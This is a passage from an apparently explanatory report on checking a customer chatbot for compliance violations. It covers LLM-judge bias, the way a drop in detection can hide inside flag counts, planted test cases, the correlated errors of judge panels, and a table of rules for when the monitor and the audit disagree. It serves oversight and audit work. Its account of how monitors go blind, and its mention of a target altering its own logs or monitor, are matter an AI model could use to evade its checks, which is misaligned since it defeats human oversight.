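*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that when researchers measured a judge's error rates once and used them to correct results for more than one model, the correction could greatly exaggerate the difference between those models. Some uncorrected comparisons were accurate, but only because the judge's errors on the two models happened to cancel. Dorner and colleagues likewise conclude that evaluators must estimate a judge's bias separately for each model.

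Replacing the judge has a similar effect, because different judges make different errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest judge reversed 32% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places, while the strongest reversed between 12% and 15%. If a company switches to a better judge, its violation count may change even though the chatbot is the same.

The number of flags is a poor guide to whether a monitor still works. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, the monthly total would drop only from about 965 to 898, and chance often moves it by 60 either way. Planted cases would reveal the change almost at once. If the company inserts 50 a month, a monitor with an 80% detection rate should catch about 40 of them. It would catch 33 or fewer by chance in only about 1 month in 70, but a monitor whose rate had fallen to 40% would almost always catch that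 few.

The planted cases only test for faults like the ones they contain, so they have to change along with the chatbot. After each major update, people should read a fresh sample of real sessions and write new cases based on what they find.

### When the monitor and the audit disagree

A confirmed violation should almost always outweigh a clean result, whichever check found the violation. If the monitor and the audit disagree about how common violations are, the company should use one of the methods above to combine their results, because neither the monitor's raw count nor a small audit is reliable by itself.

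A human verdict shouldn't automatically override the monitor's. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was better at the task, and a tired reader can overlook a disclosure that the monitor caught. If the dispute is over a recorded fact, such as whether the database matched a caller's PIN, the database entry should normally settle it. People who know the rule should decide disputes over what it means. If the company has kept complete logs, it can then run the corrected monitor over old sessions, so one auditor's discovery can lead to a search of the whole year.

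Agreement among several judge models is weaker evidence than it may seem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimates that, on three language tasks, a panel of 32 judges was equivalent to about 2 to 6.5 human votes, depending on the task and the measure. Choosing a better mix of judges helped more than increasing their number. If ten related models pass a session and one careful reader finds a disclosure in it, the company should not count the models' verdicts as ten independent votes against the reader's one.

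The table applies these points to five features of a disagreement. Its last column shows which entries rest on reasoning and which on tested findings. Nobody seems to have tested all the rules together in a working compliance programme.

| Feature | Which source should prevail | When to hold an unscheduled audit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A flag for serious harm stands until a person has read the session, even if the last audit was clean | A person confirms a serious violation that the monitor passed | Reasoning |
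| Reversibility | If an action cannot be undone, the more cautious verdict prevails and the system waits. If it can be undone, the system may proceed and a person reviews it later | The system completes an irreversible action that either check had questioned | Reasoning |
| Rarity | For rare violations, confirmed flags outweigh a clean random audit. For common ones, a random audit outweighs the monitor's raw count | An audit of 500 unflagged sessions finds two or more violations, which has only a 2% chance in the example | Calculation from the example |
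| Drift | Recent human labels outweigh a correction based on older ones | The developer changes the target, the judge, their instructions or the rule, or the monitor catches 33 or fewer of 50 planted cases | Researchers have tested the harm from reusing old error rates. The thresholds are calculations |
| Shared origin | A human verdict based on the raw evidence outweighs agreement among related models | An outsider finds a fault that every internal check passed, or the target gains a way to alter its own logs or monitor | Researchers have tested the overlap in errors. The rule for conflicts is reasoning |
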